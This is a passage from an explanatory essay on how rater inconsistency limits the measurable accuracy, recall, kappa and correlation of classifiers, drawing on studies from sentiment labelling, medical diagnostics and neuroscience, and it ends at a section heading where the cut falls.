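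Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, avoided the problem by using the same metrics for both comparisons. They simulated two annotators who label items as positive or negative. Each item has a value *x* drawn from a standard normal distribution, and each annotator independently labels it positive with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). An item with *x* = 0 gets a positive label half the time, and one with *x* = 2 gets one 88% of the time. They trained a simple statistical model on 1,000 labelled items and used it to predict the labels of 100 new ones. Over 100 repetitions, the model's average kappa with the annotators was about 0.35, while the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.16.

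The two simulated annotators follow the same rule, so they could also be one person labelling the test items twice. Richie and colleagues point this out and conclude that self-agreement isn't a ceiling on the classifier's accuracy either.

The flip rates in their set-up are known, so the bounds can be checked against the actual ceiling. The flip rates imply a self-agreement of about 58.7%, which puts the ceiling between 58.7% and 70.9%. Averaging the probability of the more likely label over all values of *x* gives the actual ceiling, about 67.5%. The two labels are equally common overall, so this corresponds to a kappa of 0.35, which the model roughly matched.

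In a second set of simulations, Richie and colleagues tested less favourable conditions. They varied how consistent the annotators were and how far their standards differed, hid from the model some of the information the annotators used, and in half of the runs made the model's predictions random too. The model still beat the annotators' agreement in 46 of the 54 combinations. With identical annotators, the case that applies to self-agreement, a model whose predictions weren't random lost in only one of nine combinations, the one where the annotators were most consistent and the model lacked the most information. This makes sense, because a very consistent rater leaves only a narrow range between self-agreement and the ceiling, and a model missing important information won't be accurate enough to reach it.

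The mistake has practical consequences. According to Richie and colleagues, SimLex-999, a collection of word pairs rated for similarity, was built partly because models had reached the level of human agreement on older collections. If models could have shown accuracy above that level, the older ratings could still have been useful.

*Label Convergence* (Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst, 2024) makes a similar inference about photographs in which people outlined objects. It compares two people's outlines of the same images and estimates that the highest possible score is 62.6 to 67.5 out of 100. The best models scored near the top of that range, and the paper concludes that models are already good enough and that researchers should work on the data. Although the formulas above don't apply directly to this score, which isn't accuracy, both sets of outlines contain errors, so a model with fewer random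 errors could exceed the two people's agreement.

### Classifiers and self-agreement on 1.6 million tweets

Among these studies, Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016) made the largest comparison of classifiers with raters' self-agreement, in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*. They hired 83 native speakers to label most of a collection of more than 1.6 million tweets in 13 European languages as negative, neutral or positive. About 15% of the tweets were labeled twice, either by the same person or by two different people.

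In five of the languages a single person labelled every tweet, just as the expert does in the counselling example. Each of these people labelled between 5,350 and 14,452 tweets a second time, so sampling error is small. The table compares the three-category limits with the accuracy of the classifier that Mozetič and colleagues chose for their main analysis:

| Language | Self-agreement | Ceiling | Classifier |
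|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian | 0.744 | 0.744 to 0.857 | 0.670 |
| Portuguese | 0.680 | 0.680 to 0.814 | 0.507 |
| Russian | 0.795 | 0.795 to 0.888 | 0.603 |
| Slovak | 0.762 | 0.762 to 0.868 | 0.684 |
| Swedish | 0.740 | 0.740 to 0.854 | 0.616 |

The comparison is slightly inexact, because the researchers merged the two labels of a repeated tweet into one before they tested the classifier. Still, the classifier is 7 to 19 points below even the lowest possible ceiling. Accuracy was also below self-agreement in all their other datasets. This doesn't show that self-agreement is the limit, because these classifiers relied mostly on which words and word pairs a tweet contained. Today's language models can use much more of a tweet's meaning.

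The classifier's accuracy was higher than the agreement between different annotators in seven of the 11 datasets for which Mozetič and colleagues measured both. They nevertheless propose that inter-rater agreement is roughly the upper limit on a classifier's performance, partly because the Polish classifier stopped improving after about 150,000 tweets, when its alpha was 0.536 and the annotators' was 0.571. But a classifier can also stop improving because it has learned all it can from word counts.

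Richie and colleagues suggest why the belief is so persistent. Inter-rater agreement and classifier performance rise and fall together, both in their simulations and in the systems that Boguslav and Cohen collected, because random errors in the labels reduce both. When most classifiers also score below inter-rater agreement, that agreement can easily look like a limit on their performance.

### What a small retest can establish

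The calculations so far treat self-agreement as known, but the organisers would have to estimate it from a sample. Suppose the expert re-marks 50 recordings and gives 40 of them the same mark as before, for a self-agreement of 80%. Wilson's method, which suits small samples, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. The upper limit on the ceiling is 88.7% if self-agreement is exactly 80%, but it ranges from 79% to 94% across that interval.

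The lower limit is the rater's self-agreement, so it is just as uncertain. Taking both into account, the ceiling could be anywhere from 67% to 94%. The classifier's 78% might be close to the best possible score or 16 points below it.

If the expert re-marked all 400 recordings and again matched 80% of them, the confidence interval for self-agreement would narrow to about 76% to 84%, and the upper limit on the ceiling would be between 86% and 91%. A larger retest can't remove the gap between the ceiling's lower and upper limits, though. Even if the organisers knew self-agreement was exactly 80%, the ceiling could be anywhere from 80% to 88.7%, depending on how the random errors are spread over the recordings.

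Errors in estimating self-agreement matter most when the rater is very inconsistent. A one-point error moves the upper limit by about 0.65 points at 80% self-agreement, compared with 1.6 points at 55%. If fewer than half of the labels match in a two-category retest, the formula has no solution because it requires the square root of a negative number. True self-agreement on two categories can't be below 50% unless the rater's standards have changed, so a result below 50% is due to either chance or such a change.

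Bias in the retest also biases the ceiling. If memory raises the expert's observed self-agreement from 82% to 91%, as in the earlier example, the ceiling rises from 90% to 95%. Adding more recordings would not correct this.

### Estimating the ceiling from several labels per item

Some researchers estimate the ceiling directly instead of calculating limits on it. They collect several labels for each item, treat the share of each label as its true probability, and average the most common label's share across items. This estimate is too high when each item has only a few labels.

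Suppose a rater is equally likely to give an item either of two labels, so the flip rate is 0.5. Three labels will all agree a quarter of the time, giving an estimated flip rate of 0, and will otherwise split two to one, giving an estimate of one third. The average estimate is 0.25, half the true value. Adding more items doesn't reduce this bias, because each has the same bias on average, but collecting more labels per item does. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* analyses this bias for two categories and derives limits on its size.

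Two passes by one rater have the same problem. If the organisers treated each recording with matching marks as certain and every other recording as a coin flip, they would estimate the ceiling as (1 + *a*)/2. For the expert with a flip rate of 0.15 on every recording, that gives 87.3%, but the true ceiling is 85%. This estimate exceeds the upper limit from the earlier formula unless self-agreement is perfect.

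Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, shows how much the estimated ceiling can depend on the choice of estimator. The data are English texts sorted into seven emotion categories by about 3.4 annotators per text, and the ceiling is for predicting the label of a randomly chosen annotator. Treating the share of a text's annotators who chose each emotion as that emotion's true probability gives a ceiling of 74.2%. A method designed to correct for small samples gives 60.9%. A representative classifier scored 61.2%, 13 points below the first ceiling and slightly above the second.

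The paper's estimates of the share of the classifier's errors that no classifier could have avoided range from 38% to 103%, depending on the estimator. After also varying some settings of the method, Inoshita concludes only that at least about a third of the errors were unavoidable.

The lowest estimates come from removing what looks like annotators' carelessness to leave only genuine ambiguity. This supports a cautious claim about emotion, but it understates the unavoidable error in a test against the recorded labels, because a predictor loses accuracy when an annotator's attention lapses as well as when a text is ambiguous.

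### Scores above the ceiling

A score between self-agreement and the upper limit is no cause for suspicion, because the rater's random errors may not all be coin flips. A score above the upper limit needs an explanation.

A score above the ceiling may be luck, because the ceiling is an expected score and any single test can come out higher or lower. With a flip rate of 0.15, a classifier that always gave the expert's usual label would match 340 of the 400 marks on average, which puts the ceiling at 85%. The standard deviation is about seven marks, so the classifier would score between 81.5% and 88.5% in roughly 95% of tests. A score of 87% is therefore unremarkable, but 95% would be very hard to explain by luck.

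The estimated ceiling may also be too low if the expert was unlucky or careless in the retest, had changed their standards since the first pass, or re-marked an unusually difficult sample.

A more serious possibility is that the classifier had access to the expert's random errors. If its training data included the test recordings with the expert's marks, it could have memorised those errors. The expert might also have seen the classifier's answers before marking and sometimes gone along with them. The expert's errors would then match the classifier's predictions, and measured accuracy would rise without any improvement in the classifier.

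Finally, the test may use different labels from those used to calculate the ceiling. If the expert reviewed the marks and corrected obvious slips before the test, the answer key contains fewer random errors than a single pass would, and a ceiling calculated from single passes doesn't apply.

Inoshita never treats a score above the estimated ceiling as evidence of superhuman performance. If a classifier beats the ceiling by more than the confidence interval allows, Inoshita's rule is to treat the result as a warning of an underestimated ceiling, leaked labels or a mismatch between the test and the ceiling. This rule is right because a classifier that judged the trainees better than the expert would sometimes contradict the expert's usual label, and each contradiction would lower its expected score.

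## Rare categories and the choice of metric

The ceiling on accuracy depends only on how often the expert slips. The ceilings on most other metrics also depend on how common each category is, and they can be very low for a rare category.

Suppose the counselling course has collected 2,000 recordings and wants to find the few in which a trainee overlooked a hint that the client was in danger. The expert would usually flag 100 of them, or 5%. The expert's flip rate is also 5%, for both kinds of recording. If a classifier always gives the expert's usual label, the expected results are:

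| | Expert flagged it | Expert did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flagged it | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Classifier did not | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |
| Total | 190 | 1,810 | 2,000 |

The classifier matches the expert on 1,900 of the 2,000 recordings, so its measured accuracy is 95%. *Recall*, also called sensitivity, is the share of recorded positives that the classifier finds, here 95 out of 190, or 50%. *Precision* is the share of the classifier's flags that match a recorded positive, here 95 out of 100. *F1* combines the two as 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision), which gives about 0.66.

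Recall is so low because the expert has far more ordinary recordings than rare ones to mislabel. The expert wrongly flags five per cent of the 1,900 ordinary recordings, and these 95 false flags equal the number of correct ones, so half of the recorded positives are wrong. Anyone who saw only the recall would conclude that the classifier misses half of the failures, although it finds all of them.

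A classifier that flags only what the expert usually flags can reach a recall of at most 50%. It can exceed that only by also flagging ordinary recordings at random. To reach 75%, it would have to flag half of the 1,900 ordinary recordings, and its precision would fall to about 14%.

A classifier that gives each recording the expert's usual label doesn't always reach the highest possible F1. Flagging another recording raises F1 if the chance that the expert flagged it is more than half the current F1. In the example, that threshold is 33% and an ordinary recording has only a 5% chance, so giving the usual label is best. But if the expert would flag some borderline recordings 40% of the time, a classifier could raise F1 by flagging them, even though the expert's usual label for them is "no".

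In the next table, the flip rate stays at 5% and only the category's frequency changes. Every row has an accuracy ceiling of 95% and self-agreement of 90.5%.

| Usually positive | Recall | Precision | F1 | Kappa, classifier and expert | Kappa, expert's two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 20% | 83% | 95% | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| 5% | 50% | 95% | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
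| 1% | 16% | 95% | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

### Recall and specificity from the rater's error rates

Raters may err more often in one direction than the other. Let *p* be the share of items whose usual label is positive. Let *e₁* be the probability that the rater records a usually positive item as negative, and *e₀* the probability that the rater records a usually negative item as positive. Let *Se* be the classifier's sensitivity against the usual label, and *Sp* its specificity, the share of usually negative items it labels negative.

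Recorded positives come from two sources. A share *p*(1 − *e₁*) of all items are usual positives that the rater recorded correctly, and the classifier flags a fraction *Se* of those. Another share (1 − *p*)*e₀* are slips, and the classifier flags a fraction 1 − *Sp* of those. Therefore

measured sensitivity = [p(1 − e₁)Se + (1 − p)e₀(1 − Sp)] / [p(1 − e₁) + (1 − p)e₀]

and, by the same reasoning for recorded negatives,

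measured specificity = [(1 − p)(1 − e₀)Sp + pe₁(1 − Se)] / [(1 − p)(1 − e₀) + pe₁]

For a classifier that always gives the label the rater usually gives each recording, *Se* and *Sp* are both 1. Its measured sensitivity (recall) is the share of the rater's positive labels that are not slips, and its precision is 1 − *e₁*. If the rater never missed a positive but still flagged 5% of the ordinary recordings, recall in the example would rise only from 50% to 51%.

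With a perfect answer key, recall doesn't depend on how common the category is, which is one reason researchers like it. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, shows that this is no longer true when the key contains errors. In one simulation, a classifier has a true recall and specificity of 80%, and the key is wrong on 10% of items in each category. By the formula above, measured recall is 50% when 10% of the items are positive and 68% when 30% are. Two research groups could therefore test the same classifier against equally careful raters and report different recall only because one group's items included a larger share of positives.

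The formulas assume that, within each category, the classifier's errors are unrelated to the rater's. Difficult items can break this assumption, because both are more likely to get them wrong. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an invented example in which a reference test detects only half of typhoid cases but never gives a false positive. A new test that detects 80% of cases has a measured sensitivity of 80% if the two tests' errors are independent. If their results have a correlation of 0.4 among infected patients, measured sensitivity rises to 96%, because the reference test also misses most of the cases that the new test misses.

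### Imperfect reference standards in medicine

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades because they often have to test new diagnostic methods against fallible ones. Malaria researchers usually use expert microscopy as the reference, but *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* reports that the individual microscopist's accuracy is usually unknown.

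Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives formulas equivalent to those above. The paper was prompted by a trial that compared a brain scan for dementia with Lewy bodies against diagnosis by clinical criteria. An earlier validation study had found that these criteria had a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 95%, so some of the scan's apparent errors were probably errors in the diagnosis.

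Suppose, for example, that the scan never errs and that 500 of 1,000 patients have the disease. The criteria correctly diagnose 415 of those 500 and wrongly diagnose 25 of the 500 healthy patients. The scan is positive in only 415 of the 440 patients diagnosed by the criteria, so its measured sensitivity is 94%. It is negative in only 475 of the 560 patients with a negative diagnosis, because the other 85 are ill, so its measured specificity is 85%.

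If only 100 of the 1,000 patients have the disease, the criteria identify 83 of them and wrongly diagnose 45 others. The scan's measured sensitivity falls to 65% (83 of 128), while its measured specificity rises to 98%. The same flawless scan would therefore look better at either confirming the disease or ruling it out, depending on how common the disease is among a clinic's patients.

The error rates here are measured against the disease itself, not a doctor's usual diagnosis, so they include both random and consistent errors. The arithmetic is the same for both kinds, as long as the scan's errors are independent of those of the diagnostic criteria.

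The rare category can also be the negative one. In *Behavior of test specificity under an imperfect gold standard*, Walker, Slipski and Natanzon (2025) simulated a flawless indicator of whether cancer patients had died. When 98% of patients had died and the reference recorded 99% of the deaths, the indicator's measured specificity was only about 67%. Among 1,000 such patients, the reference lists as alive the 20 survivors and about ten patients who had died. The researchers also compared real cancer data with the National Death Index, a US register of deaths, and found closely matching results.

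McHugh, Snyder and Yager (2019), in *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations*, examined a trial of a blood test meant to distinguish sepsis from inflammation without infection. The reference diagnoses came from three doctors, who independently judged each of the 447 patients from their records. The researchers measured the test by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

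AUC was 0.89 for the 290 patients on whom the three doctors and the hospital's own investigators all agreed, 0.85 for the 410 with a majority diagnosis, and 0.82 for all 447. McHugh and colleagues then added random errors to the 290 undisputed diagnoses at the rates implied by the doctors' disagreements. This lowered AUC to 0.84 and 0.82, close to the observed 0.85 and 0.82. For patients with pneumonia and similar infections, whose diagnoses were the most disputed, the simulation predicted 0.68 and the observed value was 0.67.

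Errors in the diagnoses are therefore enough to explain the decline. They may not be the only cause, because patients the doctors disagree about could also be harder for the blood test to classify.

AUC has a ceiling as well. If a share *v₁* of the recorded positives and *v₀* of the recorded negatives are correct,

measured AUC = ½ + (AUC − ½)(v₁ + v₀ − 1)

In the counselling example, *v₁* is 0.5 and *v₀* is 0.997, so a classifier that separated the two kinds of recording perfectly would have a measured AUC of only 0.75.

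The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) addresses the problem partly through vocabulary. It recommends using the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" only for comparisons with the best available method of establishing a condition. For any other comparison, companies should make the same calculations but call the results positive and negative percent agreement. The guidance also warns that enrolling more patients does not reduce bias.

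### Why kappa can be low when agreement is high

Self-agreement of 90.5% gives no hint that half of the expert's flags are slips. Kappa does better. If the expert marked the 2,000 recordings twice, with the same standards and no memory of the first pass, the expected results would be:

| First pass | Second: flagged | Second: not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 95 | 190 |
| Not flagged | 95 | 1,715 | 1,810 |
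| Total | 190 | 1,810 | 2,000 |

The passes match on 1,810 recordings (90.5%), but they would match on 82.8% by chance, since the expert leaves most recordings unflagged on both passes. Kappa is (0.905 − 0.828) / (1 − 0.828), or about 0.45. The table also shows that the second pass repeats only half of the first pass's flags.

When a rater's slips depend only on the category, this kappa equals

kappa = (1 − e₁ − e₀)² × p(1 − p) / [q(1 − q)]

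where *q* is the share of items the rater records as positive. The correlation between the usual label and the recorded label is the square root of this, here √0.45, or 0.67. The reason is that two passes are each one step away from the usual label, so their correlation with each other is the product of two equal correlations with it. (Ratings on a scale follow a similar square-root rule.)

For labels with two categories, this correlation is also called the Matthews correlation coefficient, which some researchers recommend as a standard measure of classifier performance. A classifier that always gave the usual label would therefore score 0.67 on it. The organisers could estimate this limit from a retest without knowing any usual labels.

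Kappa can be close to zero even when most labels match, as with the German describer's "contextual gap" tag. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), a language model labelled steps in the reasoning of AI research agents and the links between those steps, and three experts reviewed a sample of the labels. Pairs of experts agreed on 92.6% of their verdicts overall, but kappa was only 0.067. The experts accepted nearly all of the labels, so chance agreement was almost as high as observed agreement.

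One pair of experts agreed on 98.8% of 415 labels and had a kappa of −0.006. These figures would result if one expert rejected two labels and the other rejected three different ones. If both had also rejected one of the labels they both accepted, agreement would still have been 98.8%, but kappa would have been about 0.28. With so few rejections, kappa is too unstable to be a good measure of how well these experts recognise errors.

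Ríos-García and colleagues prefer prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, which was 0.853 overall. With two categories, this version of kappa is twice the observed agreement minus one, so it adds no information to the raw percentage. It also treats both verdicts as equally likely by chance, although the experts accepted nearly everything. James describes another alternative, Gwet's AC1, which is more stable when one category dominates. It would be about 0.99 for the pair above.

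These high values support the claim that the experts rarely disagreed. They don't show that the experts would notice the same errors, which usually matters more for a rare category. The number of rejections each expert made, and how many they shared, would show whether they notice the same errors more clearly than any single coefficient.

### Required error rates that cannot be demonstrated

People who build detectors of rare failures often need a very low miss rate, which is one minus recall. Suppose the course organisers will use their classifier only if it misses at most 1% of the recordings in which a trainee overlooked danger. The classifier in the example has a miss rate of 50% when measured against the expert's labels, even though it misses none of the recordings that the expert would usually flag.

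When the two categories are equally common and the rater slips equally often in both directions, a flawless detector's measured miss rate equals the flip rate. A rater who slips on more than 1% of items therefore can't be used to demonstrate a 1% miss rate. For a rare category, the flip rate must be much lower. In the example, the expert correctly flags 95 recordings, so a single false flag among the 1,900 ordinary recordings would account for about 1% of the recorded positives.

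McHugh and colleagues considered a trial that requires a sensitivity of 99%. They calculated that if the reference misclassifies 5% of patients, a perfect test would fail with a probability above 99.999%. The probability of failure rises with the size of the trial. With only 100 recorded positives, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, a perfect test would still pass about 4% of the time, because the reference would sometimes contain no more than one error.

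To meet the organisers' requirement of finding 99% of the recorded positives, a detector would have to flag about 98% of the ordinary recordings, which would make it useless. The requirement would then favour this detector over a flawless one.

The expert's labels also make it hard to tell good detectors from mediocre ones. Among detectors that raise no false alarms, one that finds 99% of the usual positives has an expected measured recall of 49.5%, and one that finds 90% has 45%. With 190 recorded positives, each measured recall has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so the better detector could easily get the lower score.

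The organisers could avoid relying on the expert's flags by staging some conversations in which an actor hints at danger and the trainee, as instructed, ignores the hint. They would then know which recordings contain the failure. To be 95% confident that the system's miss rate is below 1%, they would need about 300 staged failures, and the system would have to detect all of them. The result would apply to real conversations only if real failures were as easy to detect as staged ones.

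## The limit on correlation when ratings are on a scale

Suppose the expert scores each trainee's patience from 0 to 10 instead of marking a pass or a fail. A program that predicts 7 when the expert gave 8 is nearly right, so the share of exact matches is no longer a good measure. Researchers usually report the correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 1 if they form a rising straight line when plotted against each other and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The expert's random errors limit this correlation, just as they limit accuracy, and the limit can be calculated with a formula from 1904.

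### Spearman's formula

Each score has two parts:

expert's score = repeatable part + random error

The repeatable part, which corresponds to the usual label, is the average score the expert would give if they could judge the recording many times afresh. Suppose that across recordings, the repeatable parts have a standard deviation of 2 points and the random errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the errors are unrelated to the repeatable parts, the variances add, so the scores have a variance of 4 + 2.25 = 6.25. Reliability is the share of this variance that comes from the repeatable parts, 4 / 6.25 = 0.64. This is also the correlation we would expect between two passes by the expert, because the passes have only the repeatable part in common.

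The program's scores can be split in the same way. A correlation is the covariance of two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. Random errors that are unrelated to everything else don't change the covariance on average, but they make both standard deviations larger. The expert's standard deviation, for example, rises from 2 to 2.5, which shrinks the correlation by a factor of 2 / 2.5 = 0.8, the square root of the reliability. The program's errors have the same effect, so

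measured correlation = underlying correlation × √(expert's reliability × program's reliability)

where the underlying correlation is the one between the two repeatable parts. A program that always gives the same recording the same score has a reliability of 1. Its ceiling against this expert is therefore √0.64 = 0.80, and a measured correlation of 0.60 corresponds to an underlying one of 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75.

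The highest possible correlation is the square root of the reliability, because reliability limits the squared correlation, which is the share of the variance in the expert's scores that a program can account for. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, describe the common mistake of treating reliability itself as the highest possible correlation. Here that mistake would turn the correlation of 0.60 into 0.60 / 0.64 = 0.94, and the program would look almost perfect.

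The psychologist Charles Spearman published the formula in a paper that the Personality Project credits with introducing the idea of reliability. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* derives the same shrinkage and points out that more observations don't remove it. If the organisers collected 4,000 recordings instead of 400, they would measure the correlation more precisely, but it would still be too low.

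### Errors that are not independent

The formula assumes that the expert's random errors are unrelated to the program's. If reliability comes from a retest, the formula also assumes that the expert's errors on the two passes are unrelated to each other. Violating these two assumptions biases the corrected correlation in opposite directions.

If the expert partly remembers their first scores, the errors on the two passes can be correlated, which violates the condition on the passes. With an error correlation of 0.5, the retest correlation rises from 0.64 to 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.82. The ceiling then appears to be 0.91, and the organisers would correct 0.60 to only 0.66 instead of 0.75.

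Errors shared between the two sides make the corrected value too high. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, studied two scores for how difficult a picture is for an image classifier to learn. Both scores change when the classifier is retrained from a different random starting point. When the two scores came from the same training run, their errors correlated at 0.28. In a simulation, an error correlation of 0.3 raised the estimate by 0.15, so they took the two scores from different runs. The counselling course would have a similar problem if the expert and the trainee discussed a conversation before either rated it.

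A change in strictness affects only some measures of reliability. If the expert scores every recording one point lower on the second pass, the correlation between the passes is still 0.64. But many researchers use an intraclass correlation, and the simplest version would fall to about 0.58 because it counts any difference between passes as error. The right figure to use for a ceiling on correlation is 0.64, because subtracting a point from every score can't change how well a program's scores correlate with the expert's.

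### A narrow range of items

Reliability depends on how much the items differ as well as on how careful the rater is. Suppose the organisers test the program only on trainees who have nearly finished the course. These trainees are more alike, so the repeatable parts might have a standard deviation of 1 point instead of 2. The expert's random errors are as large as before, but reliability falls to 1 / (1 + 2.25) = 0.31 and the ceiling to 0.55. If the organisers still used the old ceiling of 0.80, they would blame the program for a low correlation that mostly reflects how similar the trainees are. Adding some deliberately terrible conversations would raise both reliability and the ceiling.

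Some reliability coefficients barely describe the rater. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) examines language models used as judges, which check responses against a list of yes-or-no criteria. Researchers sometimes use such data to calculate KR-20, a coefficient that depends on how strongly the verdicts on different criteria correlate. In one case a judge's KR-20 was only 0.52, but a judge that made no errors would have received the same value on those responses.

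### A badly estimated reliability

The correction divides by an estimate, which is imprecise when the retest is small. If the expert scores 30 recordings twice and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.64, the 95% confidence interval for reliability runs from about 0.36 to 0.81. The corrected correlation could be from 0.67 to 0.995, even if the measured 0.60 were exact. With 400 recordings, the range would be 0.72 to 0.79.

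When reliability is low, the corrected correlation can fall outside the possible range of −1 to 1. Li and Ni calculated the correlation between their two difficulty scores separately for each of 100 categories of picture, with about 500 pictures per category and two training runs. The corrected correlation was outside the range in 70 categories. The largest was about 24,000, because some of the estimated reliabilities were close to zero. Cutting such values back to 1 can still leave more error than making no correction. In a simulation with 50 items and reliabilities of 0.2, the average squared error was 0.52 when values were cut back and 0.12 with no correction.

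*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) had a milder form of this problem. For a set of peer reviews, one of its two versions of the correction gave a correlation above 1 in 42% of random resamples.

Li and Ni proved that the average squared error of the formula is infinite even when reliability is estimated from different data than the correlation. The estimated reliability can fall arbitrarily close to zero, and although this is rare, the resulting errors are large enough to make the average infinite. This matters mainly when there are few items and reliability is low, since the chance of an estimate near zero falls exponentially as items are added.

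Li and Ni propose correcting a correlation only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper ends of their confidence intervals, which makes the correction too small more often than too large. In simulations with 500 items, this reduced the average squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. With at most 50 items and reliabilities of 0.2, the rule allowed no correction in 84% to 94% of runs, which is sensible because the data contained too little information for one. Applied to all 50,000 pictures at once, the rule corrected a correlation of 0.64 to 0.88.

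### One rater's retest and agreement between raters

Researchers also calculate reliability from several people's ratings, but this treats a rater's lasting personal opinions as error. Suppose any qualified rater would share 2.5 of the variance of 4 in the expert's repeatable scores, and the other 1.5 comes from personal opinions, such as a dislike of long silences. A second expert with different opinions but the same variances would share only the 2.5, so the correlation between the two experts' ratings would be 2.5 / 6.25 = 0.40.

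If the organisers put 0.40 into the formula, they get a ceiling of 0.63 and a corrected correlation of 0.95. That ceiling applies to a program that has learned only what experts have in common. A program trained on the first expert's scores can also learn that this expert dislikes silences, so it could reach 0.80, and its 0.60 is less impressive than the corrected figure suggests. The organisers need the retest if they want to replace this particular expert, and several raters if they want to know what experts in general would say.

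In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), a study of spoken English tests, the average fluency score from 80 raters had a reliability of 0.979, but a single rater's score had a reliability of only 0.371. A perfect program could therefore reach a correlation of 0.99 with the panel's average. The expected correlation for a typical rater is √(0.371 × 0.979) = 0.60, and the measured value was 0.62. The paper rightly warns against treating its system's corrected correlation of 0.83 as a human standard. Its "single-human ceiling" is the level a typical rater reaches, and a good program can exceed it.

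Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, report both kinds of figure. They asked 304 people how likely someone would be to use phrases such as "a chiseled jawline" to describe a woman, a man or a non-binary person. One benchmark is the average correlation between one person's ratings and the mean of everyone else's, and the other is the square root of the reliability of the mean ratings. Only the square root is a ceiling for language models, though Wan, Lin and Kreiss describe both as ceilings.

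Correcting for reliability can't remove a real difference between groups of raters. Both panels in Narayanan's comparison were reliable, so the correction would barely change the gap between the automated judge's correlations with the experts (0.43 to 0.61) and with the crowdworkers (0.03 to 0.07).

### Ceilings from unequal numbers of ratings

In many datasets, some items have far more ratings than others, and people disagree more about some items. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives a ceiling for such data. The target is each item's average rating, and the ideal predictor gives the average that an item would have if it were rated endlessly. The ceiling is

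ρ-Perfect = √((variance of the average ratings − mean noise variance) / variance of the average ratings)

An item's noise variance is estimated as the variance of its ratings divided by the number of ratings. The formula uses only the mean of these values across items, so it doesn't matter if the noise is concentrated in a few difficult items. If every item has the same number of ratings, the square of ρ-Perfect equals a standard intraclass correlation. The two differ when the number of ratings varies. In a collection of films with between 5 and 583 ratings each, a common intraclass correlation put reliability at 0.90, while the square of ρ-Perfect was 0.72, close to the correlation of 0.73 between two halves of the raters.

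This comparison was part of a wider check. The square of a correct ceiling should equal the correlation between two independent rounds of rating, but Cumlin knew of no public dataset with two full rounds. Instead, Cumlin repeatedly split the raters of four datasets into two groups, estimated ρ-Perfect from one group, and compared its square with the correlation between the groups:

| Ratings | Square of ρ-Perfect | Correlation between groups |
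|---|---|---|
| Speech quality (BVCC) | 0.798 | 0.801 |
| Films (MovieLens) | 0.734 | 0.728 |
| Speech quality (SOMOS) | 0.258 | 0.297 |
| Intensity of emotion in music (MERP) | 0.499 | 0.502 |

The match is close except for a small underestimate in the third row. Because the two groups contain different people, the match supports using the method to predict what people think on average, but it doesn't show how consistent any one person is. The organisers could apply the same formula to several passes by one expert, provided that remembering earlier ratings doesn't make the expert's errors correlated. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with three ratings each.

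The method can help explain why a program does badly on some items. Cumlin applied it to a program that predicts how good recorded speech sounds. Over all 2,500 clips, the program had a correlation of 0.873 with listeners' average ratings, against a ceiling of 0.954. For clips with bursts of distortion, the correlation was only 0.392 and the ceiling was 0.701. The lower ceiling means that the ratings of these clips were less reliable, but the program also reached only 56% of that ceiling, compared with 92% for all clips.

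Noise in the ratings was an even smaller part of the problem in a project to find pedestrian routes that feel safe. Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, compared their program's predictions with local people's ratings of 494 street images. The correlation was 0.262, and disagreement between the raters limited it to at most 0.737, so most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation must have some other cause. A version that scored 44% higher on a standard benchmark did no better on the local ratings, with a correlation of 0.250.

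### When the repeated measurements differ

Maier and colleagues tested the methods that neuroscientists use to estimate ceilings. These neuroscientists test how well a model predicts the brain's response to pictures or films, and they estimate the noise by showing the same material repeatedly. Maier and colleagues derived formulas for what each method estimates and compared them with simulated recordings, for which the true ceiling is known. They also checked whether three real datasets followed the same patterns.

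If every repetition evokes the same underlying response, the two usual methods for averaged recordings are accurate apart from small-sample errors. If the repetitions come from different people, whose brains respond differently, both methods count those differences as noise and underestimate the ceiling. The underestimate shrinks as more people are added. But when the aim is to predict one person's response, comparing that person with the group's average gives too low a ceiling however large the group is. Similarly, if the organisers compared the expert with the average of many other experts, they would get a ceiling of 0.63 instead of 0.80.

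Noise shared between repetitions makes every estimate too high. Even repetitions with a single person may not be equivalent, since someone can respond differently to a picture once it is familiar. The same may be true of an expert who scores a recording for the second time.

When only a lower limit on the ceiling is available, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a range. It runs from the measured correlation to that correlation divided by the lower limit, with a maximum of 1. For the counselling program, a comparison between experts would give a range of 0.60 to 0.95, which is wide but includes the retest value of 0.75.

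### An audit with one rating per response

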